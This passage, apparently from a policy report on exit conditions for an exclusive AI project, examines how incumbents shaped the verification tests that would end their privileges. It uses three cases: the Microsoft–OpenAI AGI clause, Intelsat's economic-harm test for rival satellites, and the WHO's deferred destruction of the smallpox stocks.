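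A system could meet one description and fail the other. Software that surpassed the best chemists, lawyers and mathematicians but could not nurse a patient or repair a roof would fit the announcement, but whether it met the contract's definition would depend on how much valuable work is physical. The contract also leaves open whether "most" refers to jobs, tasks or wages, and whether the system must beat an average worker or a very good one. The published definition gave the parties an exit criterion but did not specify what evidence would be enough to show that a system had met it.

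At first, OpenAI could decide for itself whether it had attained AGI. VentureBeat reported OpenAI's position that the six members of its nonprofit board would make that decision, and that an AGI system would be "excluded from IP [intellectual property] licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". Microsoft had no seat on that board.

Under the contract, OpenAI could gain by declaring AGI early, but it needed Microsoft's money and computers too much to want to. GeekWire went through more than 200 documents, many of them exhibits in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. (Musk's side chose the exhibits to support his claims, so they are a partial record.) Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, wrote in 2022 that the goal people cited most inside the company was $100 million in revenue. Sam Altman had told employees that Microsoft required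 it before investing as much as $10 billion more. Declaring AGI that year would have been implausible and would have put the investment at risk.

Microsoft also had protection outside the clause. An OpenAI memo of June 2019 lists Microsoft's approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to OpenAI's structure. These decisions needed approval from investors who had contributed a majority of the outside money, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of it.

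Microsoft's influence extended to the verifier, OpenAI's board, in November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, offered to hire Altman and his staff. While negotiating his return, Altman exchanged messages about candidates for a new board with Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Nadella answered "No" to one name, and Scott gave another a "strong no". GeekWire calls this something close to a "shadow veto". None of the messages it describes concerns the AGI clause, but the exchange let Microsoft object to people who could end its rights, a role the contract did not give it.

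### The reported profit test

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023, and the companies changed the clause. They kept the new terms confidential, so what follows relies on press reports. In December 2024 The Information, as quoted by Willison, reported that under the new terms OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" due to its earliest investors. OpenAI had capped those profits, and the maximum total was about $100 billion.

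Accounts of this test differ on important details. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the systems must generate the profits. According to a later Decoder article, also based on The Information, they need only be capable of generating them. The later article describes the test as an addition to the original clause, called "Sufficient AGI", with a figure for Microsoft of $92 billion that had since risen. OpenAI's board would decide whether the test was met, but Microsoft had to approve the method. The earlier article also cites a source who claimed that Microsoft would receive everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. If that was right, Microsoft would have lost much less from a declaration than the 2025 dispute suggests.

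OpenAI could not have met a test of actual profits for years, because it was losing money and expected its first annual profit in 2029. The ability to earn $100 billion depends instead on a forecast of prices, costs and competition, and OpenAI already had reason to make optimistic forecasts because it was raising money. Microsoft was entitled to part of the profits, so to resist an early finding that OpenAI had this ability, it would have had to argue that its own investment was worth less.

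Profit is also a poor measure of what a system can do. A company with a famous product and weak competitors might earn $100 billion from ordinary software. If several companies built AGI, competition might leave each of them with little profit. The test was a good measure of whether OpenAI could pay its investors in full, so the $100 billion threshold made sense as a condition for ending exclusivity, even though the parties had attached it to a definition of AGI.

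The change reduced OpenAI's freedom to declare AGI early, at least under the profit test, because Microsoft could withhold approval of the method. It is unclear from the reports whether the board could still rely on the older definition alone, though The Decoder's account of 2025 implies that it could.

### The dispute of 2025

By 2025 OpenAI wanted to convert its for-profit arm into a more conventional company and eventually sell shares to the public. This was a "Major Decision", so it needed Microsoft's approval. According to The Decoder, Microsoft withheld that approval because it wanted to remove the AGI clause and keep its rights beyond 2030. OpenAI refused to drop the clause and also wanted to pay Microsoft less than the agreed 20% of its revenue.

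The two chief executives disagreed about how close AGI was, and each man's view suited his company. Altman suggested that it was within sight. Nadella dismissed such claims as hype and benchmark-hacking, and proposed testing instead whether the world economy grew by 10% a year. His complaint about benchmarks is a fair use of Goodhart's law, but his alternative would have postponed the milestone more or less indefinitely, since growth depends on power stations, regulation and how quickly firms change their habits, as well as on what AI can do. The companies also discussed replacing AGI with "artificial superintelligence", which would have kept the clause but moved the milestone further away.

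Whether OpenAI planned to declare AGI early is much less certain than its power to do so:

- Fortune (2025) states as fact that OpenAI alone could decide, and only as a report that Microsoft feared a premature declaration.
- OODA Loop carries part of a press report in which people familiar with the matter said that Altman and other executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI.
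- Windows Central's *OpenAI won't sever its ties with Microsoft, even after declaring AGI* mentions claims that OpenAI was plotting to do so by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. The article does not name anyone who made the claims.

Only the Windows Central article claims there was a plan to announce AGI falsely, which is different from believing that AGI is near. A coding agent would also have been weak evidence of AGI under the 2019 definition, because programming is a small part of economically valuable work. The plan is plausible mainly because nobody outside OpenAI had to accept the evidence.

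TechRadar's *OpenAI has a new scale* relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had divided the path to AGI into five internal levels, with ChatGPT at Level 1 and its newest work close to Level 2. In a dispute over the contract, OpenAI could argue that a middle level already met the contract's definition of AGI, and Microsoft could answer that OpenAI's own scale showed several levels still to go.

Musk also wanted an early finding of AGI, though he was neither the incumbent nor the verifier. Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI* describes his allegation that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was already AGI. A court that agreed would have cast doubt on Microsoft's right to use the model. Musk had left OpenAI and ran a competing AI company, so he might have gained from the finding regardless of what GPT-4 could do.

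The outcome depended more on a deadline than on any of these arguments. New financing from the Japanese investor SoftBank required OpenAI to complete its conversion by the end of the year, and *OpenAI has an AGI problem* put the possible loss at $10 billion. Microsoft could wait because, as The Decoder pointed out, stalling would have kept its existing rights in place. Deadlock therefore favoured Microsoft, even though OpenAI controlled the definition of AGI. It would likewise favour the incumbent under a treaty whose restrictions continue by default.

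The two sides also disagreed about what OpenAI was worth. According to GeekWire, Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, estimated $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, estimated $353 billion. The banks differed by a factor of two to three over a company whose accounts they could examine, so experts hired by rival parties would probably differ at least as widely over whether a machine had become generally intelligent.

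### The expert panel

The settlement of October 28, 2025 gave Microsoft about 27% of the converted company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI (2025) set out the new terms. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft kept its exclusive rights "until Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)", and the other provisions combined the milestone with dates:

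- Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and now included models developed after AGI.
- Its rights to research, meaning the confidential methods behind the models, would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, although it could spread the payments over a longer period.

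Microsoft could now also pursue AGI by itself or with others. According to The Decoder, The Wall Street Journal had reported that the earlier contract barred it from doing so until 2030.

An early finding of AGI could still save OpenAI a lot of money. Its 2025 revenue was more than $20 billion, so if the 20% share applied to all of it, ending the share would have saved over $4 billion a year, and more as revenue grew. But the finding had become less dangerous for Microsoft, which would keep the models until 2032 whatever the panel decided. The dispute over research rights would also matter less each year, because those rights would end by 2030 anyway. A verified declaration in 2029 could have ended them only a year or so early.

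Microsoft even gained a small reason to welcome a declaration, because if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to build AGI before one was made, it had to keep its models below certain limits on computing power. The limits were well above the size of the leading systems of the day, so they probably mattered little at first.

The panel protected Microsoft against a premature declaration of AGI, but not against OpenAI failing to declare it, because under the published terms only OpenAI could start the process. This was a minor gap, since OpenAI had more to gain from declaring AGI than from not declaring it. The same procedure would be nearly useless in an exclusive project run by incumbents, because they would control whether the panel was called and would prefer never to call it.

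The companies did not announce who would choose the panel, what evidence it would see, how it would vote, how long it could take or how they defined AGI. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether the panel would have been sound or easy to manipulate, so it is weak evidence about expert panels in general, which a later section considers.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon. Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement, which Microsoft published and Willison dates to February 27, that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it had not changed. They still did not disclose the definition. The companies thereby kept the October incentives in place and assured Microsoft's shareholders that OpenAI's new investors had not altered the exit.

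The same statement shows that the parties could also contest exclusivity by disputing what it covers. The October announcement had referred to exclusivity for OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. The February statement referred to exclusivity for "stateless" APIs, which keep no memory of a customer's earlier requests. Meanwhile, Amazon had agreed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents. A narrow reading of Microsoft's exclusive rights could let OpenAI sell more through competitors without any finding of AGI. Members of an exclusive project could similarly get around its exclusivity by arguing over which systems count as frontier AI.

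### Dates and caps

On April 27, 2026, the companies amended the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft would keep a non-exclusive licence to its models and products through 2032, and that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft would stop sharing revenue with OpenAI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but the total would be capped. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives the percentage as 20 and notes that the companies did not disclose the cap.

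The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison infers from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Verge agrees. This is very likely right for exclusivity and revenue, since a finding of AGI can no longer affect either. It is less certain for the research rights, which were to end when AGI was verified or in 2030. OpenAI did not mention those rights in April, so the panel may still have a formal role there, though probably not one important enough to cause much of a dispute.

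Under the published terms, OpenAI no longer gains by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft no longer gains by delaying a declaration. OpenAI could still try to push income past the end of 2030, for example, but the cap limits how much it could gain this way, and accountants know how to check for such shifts.

The companies' stated reason for the change was predictability, and OpenAI said the amendment would bring both sides "long-term clarity" and greater certainty. That fits the history, because a single disputed finding could have shifted billions of dollars a year, and both companies had to explain their prospects to investors who could not estimate when a secretive panel might rule. With a date and a cap, each side could calculate the most it would pay or receive.

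Exclusivity had also become less valuable to Microsoft. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, observes that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google, so the amendment seemed to approve what was happening anyway. Her colleague Wes Miller read it partly as an acknowledgement that neither company was clearly in the lead any more. Another colleague, David Berry, noted that Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI and working with Anthropic. An incumbent has less reason to defend a monopoly rent that is shrinking. We cannot tell from the announcements how much this mattered compared with the wish for certainty.

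### What a treaty could not copy

First, an exclusive project would lack competition. Microsoft's exclusive licence lost value because other developers built models as good as OpenAI's. A treaty that barred everyone else from frontier AI would prevent such competition, and the incumbents' rent would probably grow as their systems improved.

Microsoft also received compensation. By the time it gave up exclusivity, it held its 27% stake in OpenAI, which had committed in October to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. This resembles the compensation for lost rent in the first section's model. States could similarly try giving former members a share of later AI revenue, but part of the members' rent would be military advantage, which is hard to value in money and which a rival government could not hand over in shares.

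Two companies can also rewrite a contract whenever both agree, and Microsoft and OpenAI did so repeatedly as their interests changed. Amending a treaty with dozens of parties might require all of them to consent and then ratify the change at home, so its drafters could not count on fixing a vague milestone a few years later. They would also usually lack a deadline like SoftBank's year-end one to force a settlement.

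Microsoft and OpenAI could accept a date in place of AGI because a wrong date would only send money to the wrong company. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2028, Microsoft will keep its licence for another four years. A wrong date in a treaty would open the field to other developers too early, and a cap on payments could not limit the damage.

The clause originally had a public purpose. According to The Decoder, it was meant to keep a world-changing technology from ending up solely in the hands of one profit-driven company. The nonprofit board was responsible for protecting it, but the conversion of October 2025 left the nonprofit as a minority shareholder in the company it had once controlled. Microsoft and OpenAI could then trade the milestone away without asking anyone else. Incumbents in an exclusive project might strike a similar bargain among themselves. The excluded states would have at least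 as much at stake as the public did here, and no more say in the result.

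## Intelsat's economic-harm test for rival satellite systems

The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat) is a closer parallel to an exclusive AI project than Microsoft's exclusive rights, because its position rested on a treaty among governments rather than a contract that two companies could rewrite. Intelsat owned the satellites that carried most telephone calls and television between continents. A member that wanted a separate international system first had to consult Intelsat on whether the new system would cause it "significant economic harm".

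Forethought, whose draft treaty for an AGI project was discussed earlier, takes Intelsat as its model. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) calls Intelsat a promising and unusually feasible design, mainly because it gave the United States control while allowing its allies some influence. But the paper concentrates on the early years and covers the end of the monopoly in a few paragraphs, though members and private companies fought over that exit in the later years.

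Almost any state could join Intelsat, so few states were excluded in the sense used here. The pressure to open the field came from members that wanted their own satellites, and later from American companies.

### The votes

Intelsat began in 1964 with interim agreements between the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Votes depended on expected use, which gave the United States 60.1%. A cap on new members' votes kept the US share from ever falling below 50.5%. The most important decisions also needed 12.5% of the vote from other members. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could delay them but not block them permanently. Comsat, a private company that Congress had created in 1962, managed the system and represented the United States.

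In exchange for these terms, the United States promised to renegotiate. Forethought reports that US negotiators tried to delay this for as long as possible to make the most of their technological lead. Talks on a permanent agreement opened in February 1969, but the interim terms applied until the new agreement came into force on February 12, 1973. Because the deadline was only for starting talks, the United States, the largest incumbent, kept its favourable terms for another four years. The "definitive arrangements" in Forethought's own draft treaty could be delayed in the same way.

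Intelsat's permanent agreement, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), capped any one member's vote on the Board of Governors, which ran the system, at 40%. A separate body, the Assembly of Parties, made findings on rival international systems. Each state had one vote there, including the United States, which had by far the largest stake. Decisions of substance needed two thirds of those present and voting. Schwartz (1986) counts 109 member countries in *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?*, a law-review comment on the dispute. If all of them voted, 37 could block any finding, whether for or against a rival.

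### What Article XIV(d) required

The test was a compromise between the United States, which wanted members to promise not to use any other satellites for international public services, and a group led by France that wanted regional systems. The negotiators agreed to allow separate systems that would not cause Intelsat "significant" harm, a word they chose as a midpoint between "any" and "substantial". According to Schwartz, neither side expected the regional systems to compete on Intelsat's own routes.

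Article XIV set different conditions for different kinds of system:

| Planned system | What Intelsat would consider |
|---|---|
| Domestic public services | Technical compatibility |
| International public services, Article XIV(d) | Technical compatibility, significant economic harm, and effects on direct links between members through Intelsat |
| Specialised services, such as weather or navigation | Technical compatibility |
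| Facilities solely for national security | Nothing, because the agreement did not apply |

The military exemption in the last row would matter much more for AI. Armed forces could run their own communications satellites without taking much business from Intelsat, but an exclusive AI project with the same exemption would leave every member free to build frontier AI for its military.

Under Article XIV(d), a member had to consult Intelsat before it built, bought or used a separate system, and had to show that the system would not cause interference or significant harm. The Director General, Intelsat's chief executive, analysed the proposal. The Board advised the Assembly, which had six months to state its findings. In practice, the six months started only when Intelsat thought it had all the information it needed, which gave the incumbent some control over the timing.

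The Assembly's findings took "the form of recommendations". Schwartz reports that Intelsat, the United States and the companies seeking to compete all agreed that these were not legally binding, although Intelsat maintained that members had to consider them in good faith and explain any refusal to follow them. A member that ignored a finding might face binding arbitration over its treaty obligations, or even expulsion, but expelling the United States would have crippled Intelsat. The voting rule also favoured the rival system on paper, because if no finding won two thirds of the Assembly, a member that had consulted properly could argue that it had done all the treaty required.

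The agreement did not define "significant". Extracts reprinted by JAXA, Japan's space agency, show that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator, looked for a definition in 1985 and found nothing helpful in the treaty or its negotiating history. A procedure the Board adopted in 1977 listed what a member must submit, such as the system's start date, its users and the traffic it would carry. Intelsat then compared its projected costs and charges with and without that traffic. The procedure set no figure above which the difference became significant.

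The main difference from an exclusive AI project is that Intelsat's test measured harm to the monopolist's revenue, whereas an AI test would measure danger to the public. An Intelsat member could openly argue that a rival should stay out because it would take customers, but an AI incumbent protecting its monopoly rent would have to hide that motive behind arguments about safety.

Intelsat had a public-interest reason for protecting its income. It charged every user the same price for the same service, so busy routes across the Atlantic helped to pay for little-used ones to poor countries. Economic harm to Intelsat could therefore also hurt the people who depended on it. An AI project that funded safety research from its sales could make a similar and partly true argument against opening the field to rivals.

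### The regional systems

By 1986 Intelsat had considered six separate international systems and found no significant harm from any of them. The reasons varied:

| System | Main decisions | Reasons for finding no significant harm |
|---|---|---|
| European system, proposed by 22 countries | 1979, expanded 1980 and 1982 | The traffic would otherwise have gone by land |
| Palapa, serving Indonesia and its neighbours | 1979 and 1980 | Remote places that Intelsat could not serve economically |
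| Arabsat, sponsored by the Arab League's members | 1980 | The traffic would otherwise have gone by land |
| Algeria's use of the Soviet Intersputnik system | 1980 | Little traffic lost |
| American domestic satellites serving Canada and other neighbours | 1982 | Using Intelsat as well would have been uneconomic for customers |

The sixth was Marisat, an American system for ships, which Intelsat approved in 1974 and again in 1982.

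These findings may all have been correct, since Intelsat could not lose traffic it would never have carried. But six approvals in six cases are weak evidence that the test was fair, because the applicants were members of the body that judged them. A country that voted against Arabsat might later need Arab votes for its own system. The cases also gave later applicants little guidance, because Intelsat decided each one on its own facts.

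Intelsat sometimes limited its approval by time or scope, and a system that exceeded the limits had to go through the process again. It also saw an advantage in letting the Europeans be the first to offer new digital services to businesses. Intelsat reasoned that they would bear the risk if the market failed and would develop customers for Intelsat if it succeeded. Staged opening could also suit an AI agreement, though a failed AI experiment might cause harm beyond the experimenter's financial losses.

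### Five companies and a presidential decision

Between March 1983 and May 1984, five American companies asked the FCC for permission to run international satellites. Four, Orion, ISI, RCA Americom and Cygnus, mainly wanted to serve the North Atlantic, Intelsat's busiest market. The fifth, PanAmSat, proposed to link the United States with Latin America. Comsat petitioned the FCC to reject all five applications.

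Both sides tried to bend the test in their favor. Orion and Cygnus argued that they would lease capacity privately to large companies, so their services were not "public" and needed only a technical check. Intelsat answered that the treaty's definition of public services, which mentions leased circuits, expressly covered the two companies' planned services. The State Department's legal adviser also rejected the companies' reading, because allowing separate systems regardless of economic harm would defeat the purpose of the treaty. ISI accepted the economic test but predicted that its system would divert just over 3% of Intelsat's traffic, in a market growing by about 16% a year. Comsat replied that growth had slowed sharply and that the right measure was the combined capacity of all the proposed systems, which would almost triple what was available on Intelsat's transatlantic routes.

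Much of this disagreement came from the choice of baseline, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose that Intelsat's costs are fixed, that its traffic grows by 16%, and that each rival then takes 3% of it. (Only ISI's figures are real here, and treating the other four as its equals is an assumption.)

| Rivals | Change in Intelsat's charge per circuit from before the growth | Change from what it would have charged without rivals |
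|---|---|---|
| One | −11% | +3% |
| Five | +1% | +18% |

The applicants preferred to assess each system alone and against existing traffic, which made the harm appear negligible, while Intelsat preferred to count all the rivals together and include its own expected growth, which made the harm appear large. Neither side had to falsify a number to get its result. An AI verifier would also have to choose whether to compare the risk of ending the monopoly with today's risk or with the risk if the monopoly continued, and whether to judge new developers separately or together.

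Intelsat's management also tried to make the test harder to pass while the applications were pending. In August 1984 Richard Colino, its Director General, proposed new criteria, including whether Intelsat could provide a rival's service, even if it did not yet do so. He also wanted a broad reading of the rule on direct links. Schwartz points out that under this reading a rival could fail merely by causing prices to vary. Since Intelsat could in principle offer almost any commercial satellite service, few rivals on its main routes would have passed easily. The Board did not adopt the proposal at its meeting in June 1985. The United States, which wanted its own companies to pass, opposed fixed numerical criteria and said it preferred flexible, case-by-case judgement, which also suited that aim.

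By then President Reagan had made the main decision, determining on November 28, 1984, that separate systems were required in the national interest. Congress had reserved this power in the 1962 law that created Comsat. Reagan did not wait for Intelsat's view on whether the new companies would harm it. In an earlier case in 1981, the government had also told the FCC that it would not consider itself bound by a negative finding from Intelsat if it had consulted in good faith.

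The treaty test still influenced what the new companies could sell. The government barred them from connecting to public switched networks, which carry ordinary telephone calls and telex messages and supplied more than 80% of Intelsat's traffic. The government expected ordinary telephone calls to use 14,185 circuits in 1988 on routes to the 18 countries it examined, or 90% of all voice circuits on those routes. Rivals could lease capacity for television or for a company's internal communications, and Intelsat would keep the core of its business.

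The FCC approved the policy in July 1985 and supplied the definition that the treaty lacked. It held that Intelsat would suffer significant harm only if its long-run revenue could not pay investors as much as they would earn on a risk-free investment. If, hypothetically, comparable investments paid 12% and risk-free ones 8%, a 10% return would count as harm but not significant harm, while a 7% return would count as significant harm. This threshold was much higher than the one implied by Intelsat's own 1977 procedure. Intelsat set its charges to cover its costs and a return, so it could often restore the return by charging more. The 1977 procedure treated such an increase as evidence of harm, but the same increase could keep the harm from being significant under the FCC's definition.

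Elsewhere in the extracts from JAXA, the FCC concludes with "reasonable assurance" that Intelsat would not suffer significant harm. The conclusion was plausible, given the ban on connecting to public networks. But the FCC also said that it owed the president's determination "the greatest deference", so it was hardly an independent verifier. The United States opened the market because its policy had changed since 1969, when the government wanted to forbid rival systems altogether. Evidence helped to set the terms of the opening.

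### PanAmSat and the national operators

PanAmSat planned a modest system of at most 12 transponders (satellite devices that receive and resend signals). Comsat objected that even this was enough to hurt Intelsat. After the FCC conditionally approved the plan, PanAmSat still had to find a foreign partner and go through consultation with Intelsat.

Finding a foreign partner was the harder problem. Most countries had a single national telephone authority, which controlled access to customers and was usually a part-owner of Intelsat. Such an authority could block a rival by refusing to deal with it, without proving any harm. American procedure also required Comsat, PanAmSat's main American opponent, to submit the proposal to Intelsat jointly with the foreign partner.

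The ban on connections to the public network protected Intelsat's revenue, and the FCC relied on national authorities that were among Intelsat's owners to enforce it at the foreign end. At the American end, the FCC required companies to swear that they would comply and to configure their office switchboards to block calls to the public network. Comsat had warned that private switchboards would make the ban unenforceable, and these rules suggest that the FCC took the warning seriously.

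PanAmSat launched its first satellite in 1988. It also sued Comsat under antitrust law, but in 1991 a federal appeals court held that Comsat was immune for what it had done as the American representative in Intelsat. Intelsat itself had legal privileges and immunities in 45 member countries, according to the OECD. By 1996 the OECD could list only "a few" private systems, naming PanAmSat, Orion and Columbia. More than a decade after Reagan's decision, permission to compete had produced only limited competition. States excluded from an AI project could have the same experience after a formal exit if the incumbents still controlled the chips, the data centres or the customers.

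### Cables, looser rules and privatisation

During the 1990s Intelsat's members loosened the test. They agreed to presume that a rival caused no significant harm if it carried no more than a set number of circuits connected to public telephone networks, and later raised that number. A numerical limit gave rivals more certainty than the old case-by-case judgement, but the members could choose it only because they had largely stopped trying to keep rivals out. By 1997 the American government was arguing for open competition, and Gleason, an official of its telecommunications agency, testified that new satellite systems had to be able to operate in a global, competitive market.

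Article XIV(d) covered only satellites and their supporting equipment, so the economic-harm test did not apply to fibre-optic cables, Intelsat's most damaging competitor. In the 1990s Intelsat lost its direct telephone traffic between pairs of countries to these cables, the business that the American ban had tried to protect. Some of the national authorities that owned Intelsat also owned cable circuits, so they could make money on cables while losing it on Intelsat. A treaty limit on computing power would leave a similar gap, because it would not cover improvements in algorithms.

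Forethought attributes Intelsat's privatisation mainly to the loss of support among rich countries. Competition forced Intelsat to cut its prices there, and because it charged all countries equal prices, it had to cut them in poor countries too, where it could otherwise have charged much more. The end of the Cold War also gave the United States less reason to use satellite links to win over developing countries. The Assembly approved the treaty amendments needed for privatisation on November 17, 2000, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. The edition published by Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs (2009) shows that the amended treaty took effect for Ireland only on November 30, 2004, years after the company became private.

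The members kept a small treaty organisation, ITSO, to make sure the private company continued to serve all countries without discrimination. ITSO later asked the American regulator to write these duties into Intelsat's licences, because it feared the company's debts might lead to bankruptcy. The members wanted oversight after the monopoly ended even though the only danger was poorer telephone service, and they had trouble giving ITSO enough power.

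## The smallpox virus stocks and the condition for destroying them

Just as Intelsat's members argued over what counted as "significant" harm, governments have argued, for longer, over what counts as "essential" research on smallpox. The disease killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab* (Asher, 2026). The World Health Organization (WHO) declared it eradicated in 1980 after a worldwide vaccination campaign, and laboratories then gave up their samples of variola, the virus that causes it. Since the early 1980s, WHO has approved stocks only in the United States and Russia. The authorised laboratories today are the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and Vector, a Russian state research centre near Novosibirsk. Soon after eradication, governments decided to eventually destroy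 these stocks too, but Asher reports that both still existed in August 2026.

As in an exclusive AI project, two incumbents have the sole right to work with something dangerous, and expert findings are supposed to decide when that right ends. But here the exit means destroying the virus so that nobody has it, and most of the states pressing for an exit wanted that rather than access for themselves. The holders also gain little money from their monopoly, whose benefits are mainly scientific standing and an advantage in biological defence.

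### From a date to a condition

WHO first planned to destroy the stocks in 1993. According to The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox*, it postponed the date under pressure from the United States and other developed countries, which wanted more research in case the disease came back. In 1994 a WHO expert committee still recommended destruction, provided that WHO kept 500,000 doses of vaccine and the seed virus for making more. WHO's Executive Board endorsed that advice in January 1996 and proposed 30 June 1999 as the date, according to the UN's *Destruction of Smallpox Virus by 1999 Recommended by Executive Board* (1996).

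The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, accepted the date in May 1996, but the stocks would be kept by default unless the Assembly took a further decision to destroy them. The three years until then were meant to produce a broader consensus. In a 1998 survey described by WHO, 74 of the 79 states that replied favoured destruction, four were undecided and only one opposed it. The other 112 members did not reply, so the result is less decisive than it looks.

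Even so, in May 1999 the Assembly postponed destruction and authorised the two laboratories to keep the virus until 2002 at the latest. According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2001), it also asked for a new group of experts to work out which studies, if any, governments needed before they could reach "global consensus" on when to destroy the stocks. Under this wording, whether the research was complete depended on agreement among governments rather than on a scientific result. A government that was not yet persuaded could always say it needed more research.

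The authorisation's 2002 expiry had changed the default on paper, but the Assembly renewed the authorisation before it ran out. The May 2002 resolution, reprinted in WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2002), notes that the research programme would not be complete by the end of the year and authorises further "temporary" retention without setting a new date.

| Assembly | Outcome | Main reason or condition |
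|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Destruction on 30 June 1999, after a further decision | Time to build consensus |
| 1999 | Retention until 2002 at the latest | Experts to identify the necessary research |
| 2002 | Retention with no end date | Research unfinished |
| 2007 | Major review in 2010, debate in 2011 | Results and remaining needs |
| 2011 | Destruction reaffirmed, date put off to 2014 | Research "crucial" to responding to an outbreak |
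| 2014 | No date | Governments still divided |
| 2016 | Debate put off to 2019 | Synthetic biology |
| 2019 | No date | Antiviral drugs still in development |
| 2024 | Continued retention endorsed, review by 2029 | Preparedness for smallpox and mpox |

Some states tried to restore a fixed date for destroying the virus. Third World Network, a campaigning organisation, reported that in a debate in the 2000s the African states proposed 30 June 2010, which they thought would leave time for the remaining work. At the 2011 Assembly, which Dawn called stormy, the United States and Russia argued for keeping the virus. CPHI Online's *WHO Meeting Decides to Delay Smallpox Demolition* counted 27 countries behind the American position and seven behind Iran, which led the opposition. The count is hard to compare with the 1998 survey because governments were answering a different question, and had to answer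 it with the United States present.

The 2024 decision is the latest. In a progress report to the 2025 Assembly, WHO proposed no date and passed on advice to continue the research. WHO inspectors visited the Atlanta laboratory again from 27 April to 1 May 2026, and WHO (2026) reports that they found nothing that needed immediate correction.

### How the list of needs grows

WHO set up its Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research in 1999 to help carry out the resolution on destruction. The two laboratories propose experiments, and the committee or a group of its specialists reviews them. WHO grants permission for a set purpose and period, and it can extend the period. The laboratories then report their results to the committee, which advises WHO on what research remains, and the Assembly decides on that advice. Only the two laboratories may use the live virus, so only they can finish the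 research, and finishing it would end their right to work with the virus.

WHO routinely extends research projects that use live smallpox virus. It reports that every proposal approved in 2013–14 was for extending an existing project. In 2018 the committee assessed ten ongoing projects, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), and WHO approved them all.

The stated needs also changed. The table compares two reports by the American Institute of Medicine with two later positions of the advisory committee. It draws on the National Academies' *Future State of Smallpox Medical Countermeasures* (2024) and WHO's 2019 report.

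| Is live virus needed for… | Institute, 1999 | Institute, 2009 | Committee, 2018 | Committee, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | Wider knowledge of virus strains needed | No | Divided | Yes, for tests near the patient |
| Vaccines | For some new types | Only for types that leave no skin lesion | No, beyond approved studies (majority) | Yes, for milder vaccines that are easy to produce |
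| Antiviral drugs | Yes, the strongest reason to keep it | Yes, for licensing | Yes (majority) | Yes |
| Genome sequencing | Yes, but not indefinitely | No, if enough DNA survives | No view reported | Yes, to finish the collection |

Diagnostic tests had come off the list by 2009 and were back on it by 2023. The National Academies attribute the return to other health emergencies, which showed how badly doctors need ready-to-use tests. But that need doesn't establish that making the tests requires live variola. In 2022 the committee itself recommended concentrating on methods that avoid the live virus, and in November 2024 it advised keeping any use of it to a minimum.

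The standard for "essential" also loosened. The National Academies' own assessment is that live virus is essential for "optimal verification" of diagnostic tests, and they say much the same of antivirals and, "arguably", of vaccines. Testing against the real virus will nearly always be better than testing against a relative, so requiring the best possible verification can justify keeping the virus for as long as anyone is making new products.

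Success in developing antiviral drugs has led to requests for more. In 1999, when the Institute of Medicine named these drugs as the strongest reason for keeping the virus, no smallpox drug had been approved. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first, tecovirimat, in July 2018. That September the committee's majority thought it prudent to develop a second drug that worked in a different way. By 2024 the National Academies were listing such a drug, brincidofovir, alongside tecovirimat, and the committee was asking both laboratories for more. There was a reasonable medical case for this, because resistance to tecovirimat had appeared in a few patients who needed long treatment for mpox (formerly monkeypox), a related and usually milder disease. But resistance can appear against any drug, so there is no obvious point at which the committee would have enough of them.

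Sequencing, by contrast, was a task that everyone agreed could be finished. The Institute of Medicine said in 1999 that researchers could start at once and that the work might justify delaying the destruction of the stocks but not keeping them indefinitely. Under the programme for 2020–23, CDC was still to complete the sequences of 40 isolates (samples from individual patients or outbreaks), and Vector was to sequence 50 of its remaining 88, which would have left 38. The two laboratories controlled how fast the work went.

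Events outside the laboratories added two more reasons. An independent group that WHO convened in 2015 concluded that synthetic biology had increased the risk of smallpox returning, because people could build the virus from published information. Researchers then made horsepox, a related virus, from scratch. From 2022 mpox spread widely, with 124,753 confirmed cases in 128 countries by the end of 2024, according to WHO's 2025 report.

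By 2024 the purpose of keeping the virus stocks had changed. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* describes it as advancing "further public health benefit" for smallpox preparedness and for mpox prevention and response. The 1999 programme was supposed to finish, but nobody could show that this new purpose had been achieved, because public health can always benefit further.

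The holders did not get everything they asked for. According to WHO (2004), the advisory committee was discussing that year whether to allow genetic engineering of variola. People's Health Movement's *Smallpox eradication* reports that governments strongly objected to American plans for it in 2005. WHO's rules now strictly prohibit genetic engineering of the virus. States without the virus could keep this category of research off the list, though they could not bring the list to an end.

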